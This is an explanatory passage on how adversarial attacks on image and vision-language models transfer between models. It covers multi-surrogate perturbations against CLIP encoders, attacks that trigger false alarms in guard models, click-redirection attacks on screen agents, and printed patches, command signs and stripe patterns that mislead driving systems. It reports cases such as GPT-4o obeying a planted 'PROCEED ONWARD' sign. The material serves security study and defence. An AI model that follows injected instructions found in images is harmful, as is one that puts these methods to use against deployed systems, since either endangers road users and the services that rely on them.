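|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second model's own weights | 1 | 1,505 | 7.8 | Practically all |
| Weights that agree at 65% of values | 0.3 | 452 | 2.3 | 98% |
| Weights that agree at 55% of values | 0.1 | 151 | 0.8 | 56% |
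| Weights that agree at 50% of values | 0 | 0 | 0 | None |
| Random | About 0.003 either way | About 4 either way | 0.02 | Under 2% |

When the cosine similarity between two models' weights is 0.3, more than a third of the weights have opposite signs, yet an attack built for the first model works almost as well on the second. It moves the second model's score over a hundred times as far as a random perturbation of the same length.

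The attack works on a second model only because the attacker can change the input more than is needed to fool the first. If he stopped as soon as the first model changed its answer, he would have to make the change 3.3 times as large to get the same drop from the second. Methods that look for the smallest possible change, such as RisingAttacK, should therefore transfer poorly unless the attacker enlarges the change they find.

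For small changes to a picture, a deep network's gradient at that picture gives the effect of each pixel on the "dog" score, as a fixed set of weights does in a linear classifier. The puzzle is why two networks trained by different people have gradients with a cosine well above zero, since unrelated directions in a space this large would have a cosine of about 0.003.

### Why separately trained models resemble each other

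Goodfellow and colleagues proposed the simplest explanation in 2014. They argued that networks behave almost linearly, so networks trained for the same task all resemble the linear classifier for that task. They reasoned that a learning method that generalises finds roughly the same weights from different samples of the data, and that similar weights have similar weaknesses. They tested this on handwritten digits by building adversarial examples on a deep network and giving them to two simpler models, a linear one and one that used radial basis functions, which respond strongly only to inputs close to a stored pattern. When both the deep network and the simpler model were wrong, the linear model picked the same wrong digit as the deep network 84.6% of the time, and the radial model did so 54.3% of the time. The linear model's higher agreement supports the linear account. But with nine possible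 wrong digits, 54.3% is also far above chance, and Goodfellow and colleagues accepted that linearity didn't explain every shared mistake.

Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, asked how many directions an attacker can use. If $k$ mutually perpendicular directions each have a cosine of at least $\alpha$ with the gradient, Pythagoras' theorem gives $k\le 1/\alpha^2$. An attacker who can push five times as far as the smallest push that works needs only $\alpha=1/5$, which allows up to 25 perpendicular directions. The more directions fool each model, the more likely it is that some fool both. On handwritten digits, they found spaces of about 25 dimensions in which perturbations built on one model also fooled another. They also found that two models' decision boundaries usually lay closer to each other than to the input, so a push that goes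 slightly past one boundary tends to cross the other too. Transfer isn't inevitable, however, because they constructed tasks that two kinds of model could both solve although attacks on one failed on the other.

Neither account explains what the shared directions consist of. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) proposed that these directions are real patterns in the data that help predict the label but that people don't use or notice. Two models trained on similar data both learn these patterns, so an attacker who adds the pattern for "ship" to a picture of a horse misleads both.

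Ilyas and colleagues chose a wrong label at random for each training picture in the CIFAR-10 collection, perturbed the picture until a network gave it that label, and then filed it under that label. To a person, the resulting collection is full of mistakes, with horses labelled as ships and frogs as trucks. They trained a fresh network on this collection alone and tested it on ordinary pictures with correct labels. It got 63% right, compared with 10% for guessing and about 95% for a network trained on the original collection. In a harder version, the wrong label was always the next category on the list, so the visible contents of a picture consistently pointed to the wrong answer. The fresh network still got 44% right. The perturbations must have contained information about real ships and trucks, because nothing else in the training set could have taught the network to recognise them. Ilyas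 and colleagues also compared several network designs and found that attacks transferred best to the designs that learned most from such perturbed pictures. Park and colleagues later adapted the experiment to universal perturbations.

Two proposals from 2025 are based on how networks store features. A network often has to represent more features than it has dimensions, so it gives them directions that are not perpendicular, which is called superposition. Suppose a network has only two dimensions for "dog", "kettle" and "bus" and spaces their directions 120 degrees apart. The three directions then add to zero, so adding one unit each of "kettle" and "bus" has the same effect as removing one unit of "dog". An attacker can therefore stop the network from detecting a dog by adding faint traces of a kettle and a bus to the image.

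*Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) applies this idea to transfer. Correlations in the training data constrain which features a network packs together and at what angles, and those angles determine which perturbations work. A second network with the same arrangement makes the same mistake, but one that packs "dog" with "apple" and "tree" instead should be immune to the kettle and the bus. There is still little evidence that superposition causes vulnerability in realistic networks. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) reports three experiments on toy models and on ResNet18, a small image classifier. Nobody can yet directly control the amount of superposition in a real network, so the ResNet18 experiment could test only whether changing a network's robustness changes its superposition, while the theory requires that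 changing superposition changes robustness.

All four accounts predict that similar training data will produce similar weaknesses, so evidence of transfer alone can't show which is right. They differ more in what they imply for defenders. If the shared directions are useful patterns, a model that ignores them must lose some accuracy. If they come from crowding, a network with enough dimensions could in principle remove the weakness without losing accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues also left open the possibility that a defender might block transfer even where each model remains vulnerable to a direct attack, which would address most of the concern about class breaks.

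Each of the newer accounts also leaves one result hard to explain. Ilyas and colleagues' fresh network learned from the misleading directions, which it should not have done if they were crosstalk peculiar to one network. The superposition account therefore works only if the data determine how networks arrange their features. The account based on predictive features does not easily explain why universal perturbations, such as the one built on VGG-19, can transfer well when Park and colleagues' fresh networks learned little from such perturbations. Perhaps the few predictive features they contain are ones that most ImageNet classifiers share, but no experiment described here tests this.

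### How attackers raise transfer

An attacker can build one perturbation against several surrogates at once. To see why this helps, suppose that each model's weights, scaled to length 1, are the sum of a part that all the models have in common and a private part unrelated to anyone else's. If any two models have a cosine of 0.3, the common part has a squared length of 0.3 and the private part 0.7. Averaging the weights of $m$ surrogates leaves the common part intact and shrinks the squared length of the rest to $0.7/m$, so the cosine with a new model is

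$$\frac{0.3}{\sqrt{0.3+0.7/m}}.$$

This is 0.30 for one surrogate, 0.44 for four and 0.51 for sixteen, and it cannot exceed 0.55. Most of the gain comes from the first few surrogates. If the models have no common part, surrogates do not help, however many are used.

Varying the input works in a similar way. The attacker randomly resizes or pads the picture at each step of the search, so the perturbation can't depend on exactly how one model lines up its pixels. (Xu and Singh's averaging over distortions does the same for robustness to handling.)

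Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, a survey of attacks on computer vision, distinguish transfer between model designs, between tasks, and between models trained on different datasets. They regard high transfer as a sign that an attack exploits something fundamental. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *X-Transfer Attacks*, tried to achieve nearly all of these kinds of transfer with a single perturbation that would also work on unseen pictures, including pictures from other collections. It was meant to work on models the attacker did not have and on tasks as different as labelling a picture and answering questions about it.

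Their targets were encoders trained with CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). This method trains an image encoder and a text encoder together on pictures and captions from the web. Each encoder turns its input into a list of numbers, called an embedding. Training moves a picture's embedding close to that of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Developers use the finished image encoder as a component of other systems, such as picture search or vision-language models (language models that also take pictures as input).

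Huang and colleagues' attack looks for the $\delta$ that moves embeddings as far as possible from where they were:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\mathrm{sim}\big(f_i(x+\delta),\,f_i(x)\big)\right],$$

where $f_1,\dots,f_k$ are surrogate encoders and "sim" measures how similar two embeddings are. The formula contains no labels and no task, so the damage reaches anything that relies on the embedding. For a targeted version, the attacker maximises the similarity between the altered picture and a sentence of his choice.

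Computing gradients for dozens of encoders at every step would be slow. The attack therefore keeps a pool of encoders and chooses a few of them each time, using a rule from the theory of slot machines, where a gambler has to divide his coins between machines that have paid well and machines he has hardly tried. Encoder $i$ gets the priority

$$R_i+\sqrt{\frac{2\ln n}{n_i}},$$

where $R_i$ is a running average of how well the encoder has withstood the perturbation, $n_i$ is how often the attack has chosen it, and $n$ is the total number of choices. Stubborn encoders and neglected ones both move up the queue. The pools contained 16, 32 and 64 encoders, and each step used a quarter of the pool. The smallest pool had four encoders from each of four network designs. Huang and colleagues built the perturbations on ImageNet pictures with a budget of $12/255$, half as large again as the usual $8/255$.

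They report that the attack succeeded more often as the pool grew, and that the perturbations outperformed six earlier universal attacks by a wide margin. They tested the perturbations on labelling without task-specific training, searching for pictures by text and text by picture, captioning, and question answering. The slot-machine rule mattered less than one might expect, since other ways of choosing surrogates also worked, and even one encoder per step could be enough. This suggests that the attack succeeds mainly because the pool is varied, as expected from the averaging argument.

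This is the closest thing to a key card among the attacks on image models so far, and Huang and colleagues have published a collection of ready-made perturbations that anyone can download. However, every target was a CLIP-type encoder or a vision-language model, so the results don't cover vision models in general. The main comparisons also average over several targets, so some may have resisted much better than others.

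### Attacks that hardly transferred

Bouzidi, Mkpong and colleagues (2026), in *Off the Rails*, attacked four planners for self-driving cars. Each planner uses camera images to score a fixed set of candidate paths and outputs the best one. Three planners belong to a family called GTRS, and the fourth is DiffusionDrive. With white-box access, the team built one universal perturbation for each planner, added it to every frame from one camera, and tried it unchanged on the other three planners.

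A benchmark graded the paths the planners chose for safety, progress and comfort on a scale from 0 to 1. The perturbation built on GTRS-DP cut that planner's grade from 0.87 to 0.09 but lowered GTRS-Dense's grade only from 0.86 to 0.78. A perturbation built on GTRS-Dense cut that planner's grade from 0.86 to 0.57 and lowered GTRS-DP's from 0.87 to 0.81. Bouzidi and colleagues report almost no transfer between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS family, though they give detailed figures only for transfer within the family.

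Their attack success rate gives a very different impression, because the team counts any fall in the grade as a success. Perturbations transferred within the family score 100% even where the grade fell by only 0.03. In another test, the team used software to paste a square of random texture into the camera pictures. This also scored 100% on one planner, although it caused no extra collisions.

The GTRS planners share an image-processing network, a method of cropping and resizing pictures, and a module that converts camera views into a map seen from above. DiffusionDrive uses a different image network and works with a quarter as many pixels. Bouzidi and colleagues attribute the failure to these differences, which is plausible, but they didn't vary them one at a time. Resizing alone may cause some of the loss, because it blurs a fine pattern before any network processes it. The researchers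 expect that using several surrogates and random resizing would improve transfer.

Shi, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf*, found an even sharper contrast in guard models, which check the pictures and text that users send to an AI service and block whatever breaks the rules. Their attack alters a harmless photograph so that a guard rejects it. It moves the photograph's embedding towards those of many unsafe pictures, so that the false alarm doesn't depend on the text sent with it. In tests on four guards with a budget of $16/255$, the altered photographs caused false alarms in 75.6% to 85.9% of cases on the guard used to build them, but in only 0.7% to 3.7% of cases on the other guards.

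The perturbations in Shi and colleagues' study seem to capture how one encoder represents unsafe pictures. The researchers describe them as capturing the general idea of unsafe content, but the poor transfer between guards is evidence against that. If a picture had features that really signal violence, other guards should flag it too, since they all learned to detect violence. The researchers themselves attribute the poor transfer to the guards' different vision encoders. Transfer was just as poor between LLaVA-Guard and Qwen-Guard, which have similar overall designs.

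The researchers did not try to make the attack transfer, however. They assumed an attacker who runs a competing service and does not want to trigger his own guard, so low transfer suited him. The figures therefore describe an attack built on a single surrogate, and an attacker who used a varied pool of encoders might achieve much higher transfer.

Screen-reading models like OS-Atlas and UGround take a screenshot and an instruction such as "open the settings" and return the coordinates where a program should click. In *MissClick*, Ran and Zhao (2026) altered screenshots within a budget of $16/255$ to make these two models return the wrong coordinates.

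| Attack and goal | Built and tested on OS-Atlas | Built and tested on UGround | OS-Atlas to UGround | UGround to OS-Atlas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MissClick, any wrong place | 75.1% | 72.9% | 17.0% | 38.6% |
| Older embedding attack, any wrong place | 58.5% | 42.2% | 14.2% | 54.7% |
| MissClick, a chosen wrong place | 44.9% | 62.7% | 3.4% | 8.7% |

Transfer is almost no help to an attacker who wants the click to land on a particular button, such as "buy". The two-model calculation suggests why. The perturbation pushes the second model less strongly than the first, and only roughly in the right direction. That may be enough to move the second model's answer out of the small region that counts as correct, but it usually won't move the answer into the small region around the chosen button, which requires the right digits for both coordinates.

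The older attack moves the screenshot's embedding as far as possible from its original position, much as X-Transfer does. When built on UGround, it was nearly as effective against OS-Atlas as when built on OS-Atlas, and it beat MissClick, the newer and stronger attack. MissClick works on the probabilities of individual digits, which may tie it more closely to the model that produces them. But the older attack did poorly when built on OS-Atlas and used against UGround, and two models are too few to show how general these results are.

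### Changing the input and changing the representation

Attackers can find strings of text that make many language models ignore their safety training, but two studies failed to find pictures that did the same across vision-language models. One of them built its pictures against eight models at once, and they still didn't transfer. To explain this, Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025) propose in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* that attacks on a model's input can transfer because every model receives the same input, but attacks on a model's internal representation can't unless the models represent things in the same way.

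They prove this for an idealised pair of models. The first computes a representation $\phi(x)$ of the input, a list of $H$ numbers, and then a score $f(x)=w\cdot\phi(x)$. The second rearranges the representation with an invertible matrix $Q$ and adjusts its weights to compensate:

$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{T}w,\qquad \tilde w\cdot\tilde\phi(x)=w\cdot QQ^{-1}\phi(x)=f(x).$$

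The two models give the same score to every possible input, so any change to the input does exactly the same damage to both. Now suppose that the attacker reaches inside and adds a vector $\delta$ to the representation itself. The first model's score changes by $w\cdot\delta$ and the second's by $w\cdot Q\delta$. If $Q$ is a rotation and $\delta$ is the best attack on the first model, which points along $w$, the share of the damage that carries over is

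$$R=\frac{w\cdot Qw}{\|w\|^2}=\cos\theta,$$

where $\theta$ is now the angle between $w$ and $Qw$.

This is the cosine from the linear example again. For a random rotation, it is as likely to be negative as positive, its typical size is $1/\sqrt{H}$, and

$$\Pr\big(|R|\ge t\big)\le 2\exp\!\Big(-\tfrac12(H-1)t^2\Big).$$

With 512 numbers in the representation, the typical cosine is 0.04, and the chance that its absolute value reaches 0.3 is at most about one in five billion. Two models can therefore give the same output for every input and still share nothing that an attack on their internal representations could exploit.

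The proof that input attacks transfer perfectly assumes that both models compute the same function, which real models never quite do. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that real networks differ by more than a rotation, and they tested the idea on ten ResNet18 classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random starting points. Universal perturbations of the images worked about as well on the other networks as on those used to build them. Perturbations added to an inner layer worked on the networks used to build them but mostly failed on the others. Some first-layer perturbations did transfer, perhaps because the networks have not yet diverged much there. The experiments allowed large perturbations. Even the smallest limit, 0.25, would let every pixel change by a quarter of its range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

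For language models, they compared text with "soft prompts", strings of numbers inserted in place of the model's representations of words. Soft prompts optimised on one model almost never worked on an independently developed one, even when the representations had the same number of dimensions. They then trained one Llama model further on three different datasets, saving copies along the way, to produce 13 closely related models. Soft prompts transferred consistently among these. The average cosine similarity between representations of the same text was above 0.9 for related models and below 0.05 for independent ones. This is good evidence for the theory, because the kind of attack stayed the same and only the relationship between the models changed.

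Pictures are the hardest case for the theory to explain. A picture is part of the input to a vision-language model, so on a simple reading of the theory, attacks on it should transfer. Gupta and colleagues reply that many of these models connect a ready-made image encoder to a ready-made language model through a small adapter, which converts the encoder's output into input for the language model. Each model's adapter learns its own conversion, so for the language model, a change to the picture amounts to a change of representation. Gupta and colleagues tested this explanation, which could otherwise look like a new label for whatever fails to transfer. No two of the models they compared had similar representations just after the adapter. When they skipped the adapter and optimised the altered representation against the language model alone, the attacks transferred.

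This is probably compatible with X-Transfer, even though its altered pictures disrupt captioning and question answering in vision-language models. X-Transfer corrupts the encoder's output, and if the encoder represents a dog as something else, every adapter passes the mistake on. Bypassing a language model's safety training with a picture is a far more specific goal, and it requires the attacker to control the adapter's output. Ran and Zhao's results show a similar gap between spoiling a click and choosing where it lands.

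Guo and colleagues, however, write that attacks on internal representations often transfer better than attacks on pixels. The disagreement may be partly about definitions. An attacker can use a surrogate model's internal representation to decide how to alter a picture, then send the picture to another model. By Gupta and colleagues' definition, this is still an attack on the input, because the attacker does not directly alter the second model's internals.

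### What puts models in the same class

Common origins are a much better guide than a common purpose to whether an attack will transfer between models. Attacks hardly transferred between DiffusionDrive and the GTRS planners, or among the four guard models, although the models in each group do the same job. They did transfer among Gupta and colleagues' ResNet18 classifiers, which had the same design, training data and training method, and among their Llama models, which descended from a single parent. They also transferred among the encoders in X-Transfer, which differed in design but had all been trained to match web pictures with captions. Transfer was partial among the GTRS planners, which shared an image network. Even a shared style of training may be enough, since Go programs that different teams trained through self-play had the same weakness.

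None of these studies varied the data, the encoder and the training method separately, so they can't show which matters most. They also differ in how hard the attackers tried. X-Transfer used up to 64 surrogates, whereas the attacks on planners, guards and screen-reading models each used one. A transfer rate of 1% from a single surrogate shows that a careless attacker will fail, but it is much weaker evidence that a determined one will.

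Owners often can't tell that two products have a common origin, because product labels don't list the encoder inside. Someone who buys from two suppliers to avoid a common failure needs to know what each product was built from.

The classes of models that a single attack can break may also be growing. Gupta and colleagues point to a hypothesis that larger models trained on more of the same internet data represent the world in increasingly similar ways. If that is right, the cosine similarity between independent models will rise as they improve, and attacks that now work only among closely related models could spread to models from different companies. Gupta and colleagues didn't test whether transfer increases with model size.

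## From image files to cameras, road signs and vehicles

Nearly all the attacks described so far gave the recogniser exact pixel values. An attacker who wants to mislead a passing car can usually only place an object in its camera's view. The camera then produces the pixels, so the attacker loses much of that precision. Researchers have nevertheless designed printed patterns and signs that work in well over half of their trials, mostly in simulators. When another team tried printed attacks on four commercial cars, nearly all the attacks failed.

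### Between the object and the pixels

In *UniAda*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues (2026) attacked three models that turn camera images directly into steering and speed commands, with white-box access to each. For a recorded drive, they computed one faint perturbation and added it to every frame of the video. This changed the steering command by 29° on average for one model and by 3.5° for the most resistant one. Nobody could do this from the roadside, because the perturbation also covers the sky and the road, and it has to stay in the same place in the frame while the scene moves past.

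A roadside object also changes size in the image with distance. If a camera shows a one-metre-wide object as 100 pixels across at ten metres, a 75 cm road sign spans 150 pixels at five metres but only 15 at fifty metres. At fifty metres, each pixel averages about 5 cm of the sign, so any finer pattern disappears. The sign also looks narrower when seen from the side.

Lighting and printing are just as damaging to small adversarial changes. If a cloud dims the scene by 10%, a pixel value of 200 falls to 180, a change more than twice the usual perturbation limit of 8. Printers can't reproduce every colour, and the camera adjusts the exposure, sharpens edges and often compresses the image before the recogniser receives it.

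A car also takes many pictures of a sign as it approaches. At 30 miles an hour and 20 frames a second, it records about 45 over the last thirty metres. Software can combine the results, so a pattern that causes errors in a few frames may not change what the car does.

### Optimising over many conditions

Attackers deal with this by building the uncertainty into the search. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (2017) introduced the standard method, called expectation over transformation. The attacker looks for the pattern $p$ that solves

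$$\min_{p\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f(t(p)),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

$P$ is the set of patterns the attacker can make, given his printer and the space he has. Each $t$ is one set of viewing conditions, with a particular distance, angle and lighting, and $t(p)$ is the resulting picture of the pattern $p$. The attacker draws these conditions from the distribution $T$. The recogniser's output is $f(t(p))$, and the loss $L$ is small when this output is close to $y^*$, the wrong answer the attacker wants. $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over all the conditions. In practice, the attacker averages over a few random conditions at each step, as Xu and Singh did with their distortions.

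For a solid object, $t$ also includes how its surface looks from each side. The review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes a 3D-printed turtle, made by Athalye and colleagues, that a classifier labelled as a rifle from most angles. The turtle is a ready-made attack that anyone can carry, but it only makes the classifier mislabel the turtle, not other objects.

Brown and colleagues went further in 2017 with the adversarial patch, probably the first printed universal attack. It is a visible pattern that an attacker can place in almost any scene, so the average has to cover background pictures $x$ as well as viewing conditions:

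$$\min_{p\in P}\ \mathbb{E}_{x\sim X,\;t\sim T}\Big[L\big(f\big((1-m_t)\odot x+m_t\odot t(p)\big),\,y^*\big)\Big].$$

The mask $m_t$ is 1 where the pattern covers the picture and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying pixel by pixel, written $\odot$, replaces the covered part of the picture with the pattern. The covered pixels may change by any amount. The attacker gives up invisibility for a strong signal in a small area, which survives printing and poor light much better than a faint one over the whole picture. People who see the pattern may take it for a sticker or an advertisement.

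The result depends on whether $T$ resembles the conditions the camera will operate in. A pattern optimised for small changes in brightness may fail at dusk. The method also optimises an average, which can be the wrong goal if one correct classification is enough to defeat the attack.

### Adversarial patches on simulated billboards

Some experimental driving systems use vision-language models to describe the road and recommend an action. In *Understanding Adversarial Transferability in Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025), Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues attacked three open-source models of this kind. They tested the attacks only in CARLA, a driving simulator, and did not try printed versions.

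In one scenario, a car travelling at 30 km/h approaches a crossing with a pedestrian on it, and an adversarial patch fills the advertising panel of a bus shelter. The attack succeeds on a frame if the model recommends continuing to drive. The team had black-box access and used about 6,000 queries to build each patch, then tested it on all three models, with five trials each.

| Adversarial patch built on | Success on Dolphins | Success on OmniDrive | Success on LeapVAD |
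|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 76.0% | 58.3% | 62.1% |
| OmniDrive | 61.7% | 84.4% | 68.5% |
| LeapVAD | 65.2% | 72.1% | 71.7% |

The rates were a few points higher in a second scenario, where a billboard was meant to make a car on a motorway turn towards a barrier. An adversarial patch optimised on all three models together succeeded in 64% to 70% of cases. Surprisingly, it did slightly worse on every model than the patch built on LeapVAD alone, so using several surrogates evidently doesn't help every kind of search.

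These rates are in contrast to Bouzidi and colleagues' tests, where attacks failed to transfer between driving planners. Fernandez and colleagues attribute the high transfer mainly to similar vision encoders, and say that attacks transfer best between Dolphins and LeapVAD, whose encoders they class together. The raw rates support this only partly at best, since the adversarial patch built on OmniDrive worked better on LeapVAD than the one built on Dolphins did. Part of the problem is the team's transfer ratio, which divides an attack's success rate on a new model by its success rate on the model it was built for. For transfer from LeapVAD to OmniDrive they give 0.85, but 72.1 divided by 71.7 is 1.01.

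The rates may also be lower on a street, because the conditions simulated during the search varied by only five pixels in position and 10% in brightness, with a slight change in contrast. The team measured how often each model gave unsafe advice with no adversarial patch in view, but the results tables omit these figures, so it is hard to tell how many of the errors the attack caused.

As a defence, the team combined the recommendations of several models. They reported that this lowered the attack success rates by 8 to 15 percentage points, to between 58% and 64%.

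### Signs that give orders

A vision-language model can also read, so an attacker may not need a strange pattern. In *CHAI*, Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) put signs with plain commands in front of such models. Their software first searches for short phrases that the target tends to obey, then adjusts the wording and colours until one sign works across a set of pictures. It needs only black-box access, although *CHAI* assumes that the attacker knows the developer's standing instructions to the model.

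The team tried three tasks. A drone had to choose the safer of two roofs for an emergency landing, another drone had to find a police car, and a driving system called DriveLM had to decide what to do at a crossing. The team inserted the signs digitally into simulator pictures for the drones and into pictures from a public collection of street scenes for DriveLM. The table shows how often the model gave the attacker's answer on pictures that were not used to design the sign.

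| Task | GPT-4o, no sign | GPT-4o, with sign | InternVL, no sign | InternVL, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a roof | 0% | 71.4% | 21.9% | 52.2% |
| Finding the police car | 0% | 91.0% | 15.0% | 66.5% |
| Driving | 2.1% | 81.9% | 33.1% | 51.3% |

A single sign can work across scenes. On GPT-4o, the roof sign succeeded on 72.8% of the pictures used to design it and 71.4% of new ones. Signs designed for a single picture succeeded 84.4% of the time on that picture but only 48.4% of the time on new ones. The signs worked less well on InternVL. In the driving task, InternVL gave the attacker's answer a third of the time without the sign, so the sign added only 18 percentage points.

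It is less clear whether one sign works across models. Burbano and colleagues designed signs separately for GPT-4o and InternVL, and they use "transferability" to mean success on new pictures, not new models. The words probably carry over to some extent, because any model that reads English gets the same command. In the police-car task on GPT-4o, the wording in plain colours had a success rate of 86.5%, against 92.0% for the full method. In the roof task the rates were 25.5% and 72.8%, so most of that sign's effect came from colours tuned to one model, which may be useless against another.

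The team also printed signs and tested them with a small robot car while a second robot blocked its path. GPT-4o generated a command to proceed in 4.3% of cases without a sign, 87.8% with a sign on the obstacle and 92.5% with a sign beside it. For InternVL, the rate rose from 17.4% without a sign to 54.3% with one on the obstacle and 42.1% with one beside it. One GPT-4o explanation mentioned a possible collision, then cited the words "PROCEED ONWARD" as evidence that it was safe to move.

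The model reads the sign correctly but goes wrong by following it, so this isn't an adversarial example in the usual sense. Training a model to read more accurately won't help, and could make things worse. Burbano and colleagues suggest filters, safety training and certified defences, but tested none of them. They also point out that a car which ignores all written instructions can't follow a road worker's sign. The system has to work out which instructions are appropriate, which people don't always manage either.

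Physical tests of related attacks have also mostly involved robots. For example, the survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) lists adversarial patches that disrupt a robot model's written reasoning, and attacks through a robot's sensors. Researchers tested the patches in simulation and physically, and the sensor attacks in simulation and on a real robot.

### Stripes and the geometry of depth

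Many vehicles and drones judge distance with a stereo camera, which is two cameras side by side. Software finds the same point in both pictures and measures the shift $d$ between its two positions. If the cameras are a distance $B$ apart and have a focal length of $f$ pixels, the depth is

$$Z=\frac{fB}{d},$$

so nearby objects shift more than distant ones. Suppose that $fB$ is 120, in units that give the depth in metres. The back of a car ten metres away then has a shift of 12 pixels.

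If the car is covered with identical stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the two pictures match equally well inside the striped area at shifts of 8, 12 and 16 pixels, which correspond to depths of 15, 10 and 7.5 metres. The software has to choose between these depths using other clues, such as the edges of the car. Moving closer doesn't resolve the ambiguity, because the shift and the stripe spacing grow in the same proportion.

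A team led by Sara Rampazzi has turned this old difficulty into an attack, according to the University of Florida press release *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds* (22 September 2026). The researchers projected a pattern like a checkerboard onto the back of a real vehicle at a test site. An autonomous vehicle's perception system underestimated the distance to part of it by enough to trigger braking. The researchers also ran simulations, and report the same weakness in several sensors, conventional algorithms and AI models. The release doesn't include the number of systems tested or any success rates. The team will present the study at a security conference in November.

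Earlier work suggests that those missing numbers matter. In *Pixel-Optimization-Free Patch Attack on Stereo Depth Estimation*, Liu, Kuang and colleagues (2025) criticize previous attacks for altering the left and right pictures separately, which no real object can do because both cameras see the same surface. In *DepthVanish*, Xing and colleagues (2025) attacked a commercial depth camera, the Intel RealSense, under real conditions, as well as two leading stereo models. But repeated textures that misled models in image files worked poorly as physical objects, and the researchers report a marked improvement only after they added regular gaps between the repeats. *Cheating Stereo Matching in Full-scale* (2025) describes camouflage that covers a whole object and makes it blend into the background, and reports missed obstacles in tests in simulation and with real stereo cameras.

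Unlike most attacks on recognisers, the stripes don't depend on any model's parameters. These systems belong to the same class because they share a geometry, and some of them were never trained. Anyone can use the attack without a surrogate model, and it can happen by accident when a camera sees a striped object such as a fence.

The same fact makes repair more plausible. Rampazzi's team changed the conventional software to detect repeated patterns and avoid choosing a wrong depth, and modified the AI models to respond differently to such patterns. They tested these defences in simulation and with a real vehicle and sensors. The University of Florida release doesn't report how much the error rate fell or whether anyone tried an adaptive attack. A system that recognises an ambiguous pattern still needs another clue to find the right distance.

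### Four cars on a car-park roof

In 2019, *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* claimed the first successful physical attack on a commercial car's sign reader. Such demonstrations usually involved one model of car, so they showed that an attack was possible but not how common the weakness was.

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, a study for the 2025 NDSS security conference, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) tested four car models from 2023 and 2024, all from popular brands in the United States. They reproduced three published attacks that use printed stickers to hide a sign from a recogniser and that had already transferred from one recogniser to another in physical tests. They built each attack on two surrogate models. Two of the cars could display stop signs and three could display speed limits (one could do both), which made 30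 combinations of car, sign, attack and surrogate. The researchers drove past each sign three times.

Of the 30 combinations, 28 never worked. The other two worked every time, and both hid the stop sign from the same car. None of the attacks worked on that car's speed-limit reader. The overall success rate was 6.7%, while the original papers had reported an average transfer success rate of 51.6%. Published rates also did not predict which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, failed on every car, although its inventors had reported success against a commercial car. The two attacks that succeeded had published rates of 18.9% and 46.1%.

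Wang and colleagues think memory explains part of this. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars still acted as if the sign were there. These cars store the type and position of a sign as soon as they detect it, and keep both until they pass it.

To see what this does to an attack, divide the approach to a sign into $m$ stretches, each long enough for the car to detect and store a sign. Let $h_j$ be the chance that a sticker hides a real sign throughout stretch $j$, and $a_j$ the chance that a fake sign registers as real there. If the stretches are independent,

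$$\Pr(\text{real sign stays hidden})=\prod_{j=1}^{m}h_j,\qquad \Pr(\text{fake sign appears})=1-\prod_{j=1}^{m}(1-a_j).$$

With five stretches and a 50% chance of success in each, the sticker hides the real sign from the car only 3% of the time, while the fake sign appears 97% of the time. Researchers who average over frames would report 50% for both.

An attacker who optimises an average can therefore choose the wrong sticker. The example below gives the chances that two hypothetical stickers will hide a sign at three distances.

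| Sticker | Far | Middle | Near | Average | Sign never detected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100% | 100% | 10% | 70% | 10% |
| B | 65% | 65% | 65% | 65% | 27% |

An attacker who compares only the averages will choose A, but B is nearly three times as likely to hide the sign for the whole approach.

Wang and colleagues also printed the three attacks and tested them outdoors against the academic models they were designed for. Averaged over distances, the success rates were 56.8%, 87.1% and 47.5%. After accounting for memory at ordinary driving speeds, they estimated rates of 6.6%, 45.1% and 5.2%. When the attacks were transferred to six other academic models, the average success rate was 39.1%, or 12.6% after the same adjustment.

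But memory can't be the whole explanation. The car that failed to detect the stop sign is one of the three with memory, and the car without memory resisted every attack. The product formula may also underestimate the attacker's chance of success. The same sticker in the same light is likely to have the same result at neighbouring distances, so the stretches aren't independent.

The test conditions may have favoured the cars. For safety, the team drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park, which gave a car about 22 seconds to detect a sign from 50 metres away. At 30 miles an hour it would have had less than four. Each combination was also tested only three times, and an attack that works half the time would fail all three runs one time in eight. But bad luck can't explain why the attacks failed in all 84 runs across 28 combinations.

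### Is every car vulnerable?

These results contradict the claim that a known sticker will defeat cars in general, but they don't show that most cars are safe. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results cover at least a third of the cars with sign readers sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four. The attacks also used one surrogate at a time, and an attacker who owned the car could keep trying new stickers until one worked.

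The two successes are serious for owners of the affected model. The sticker works without access to the car's software and is probably a class break against every car with the same sign reader. But we can infer little from it about another manufacturer's car, or even about how the same car reads other signs.

Headline writers often skip this step. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports on Burbano and colleagues' study, in which the only physical vehicle was the small robot car. Their result may well matter for future cars that use a vision-language model to make driving decisions. It doesn't apply to a sign reader that can only recognise a fixed list of signs, because such a system can't follow written instructions.

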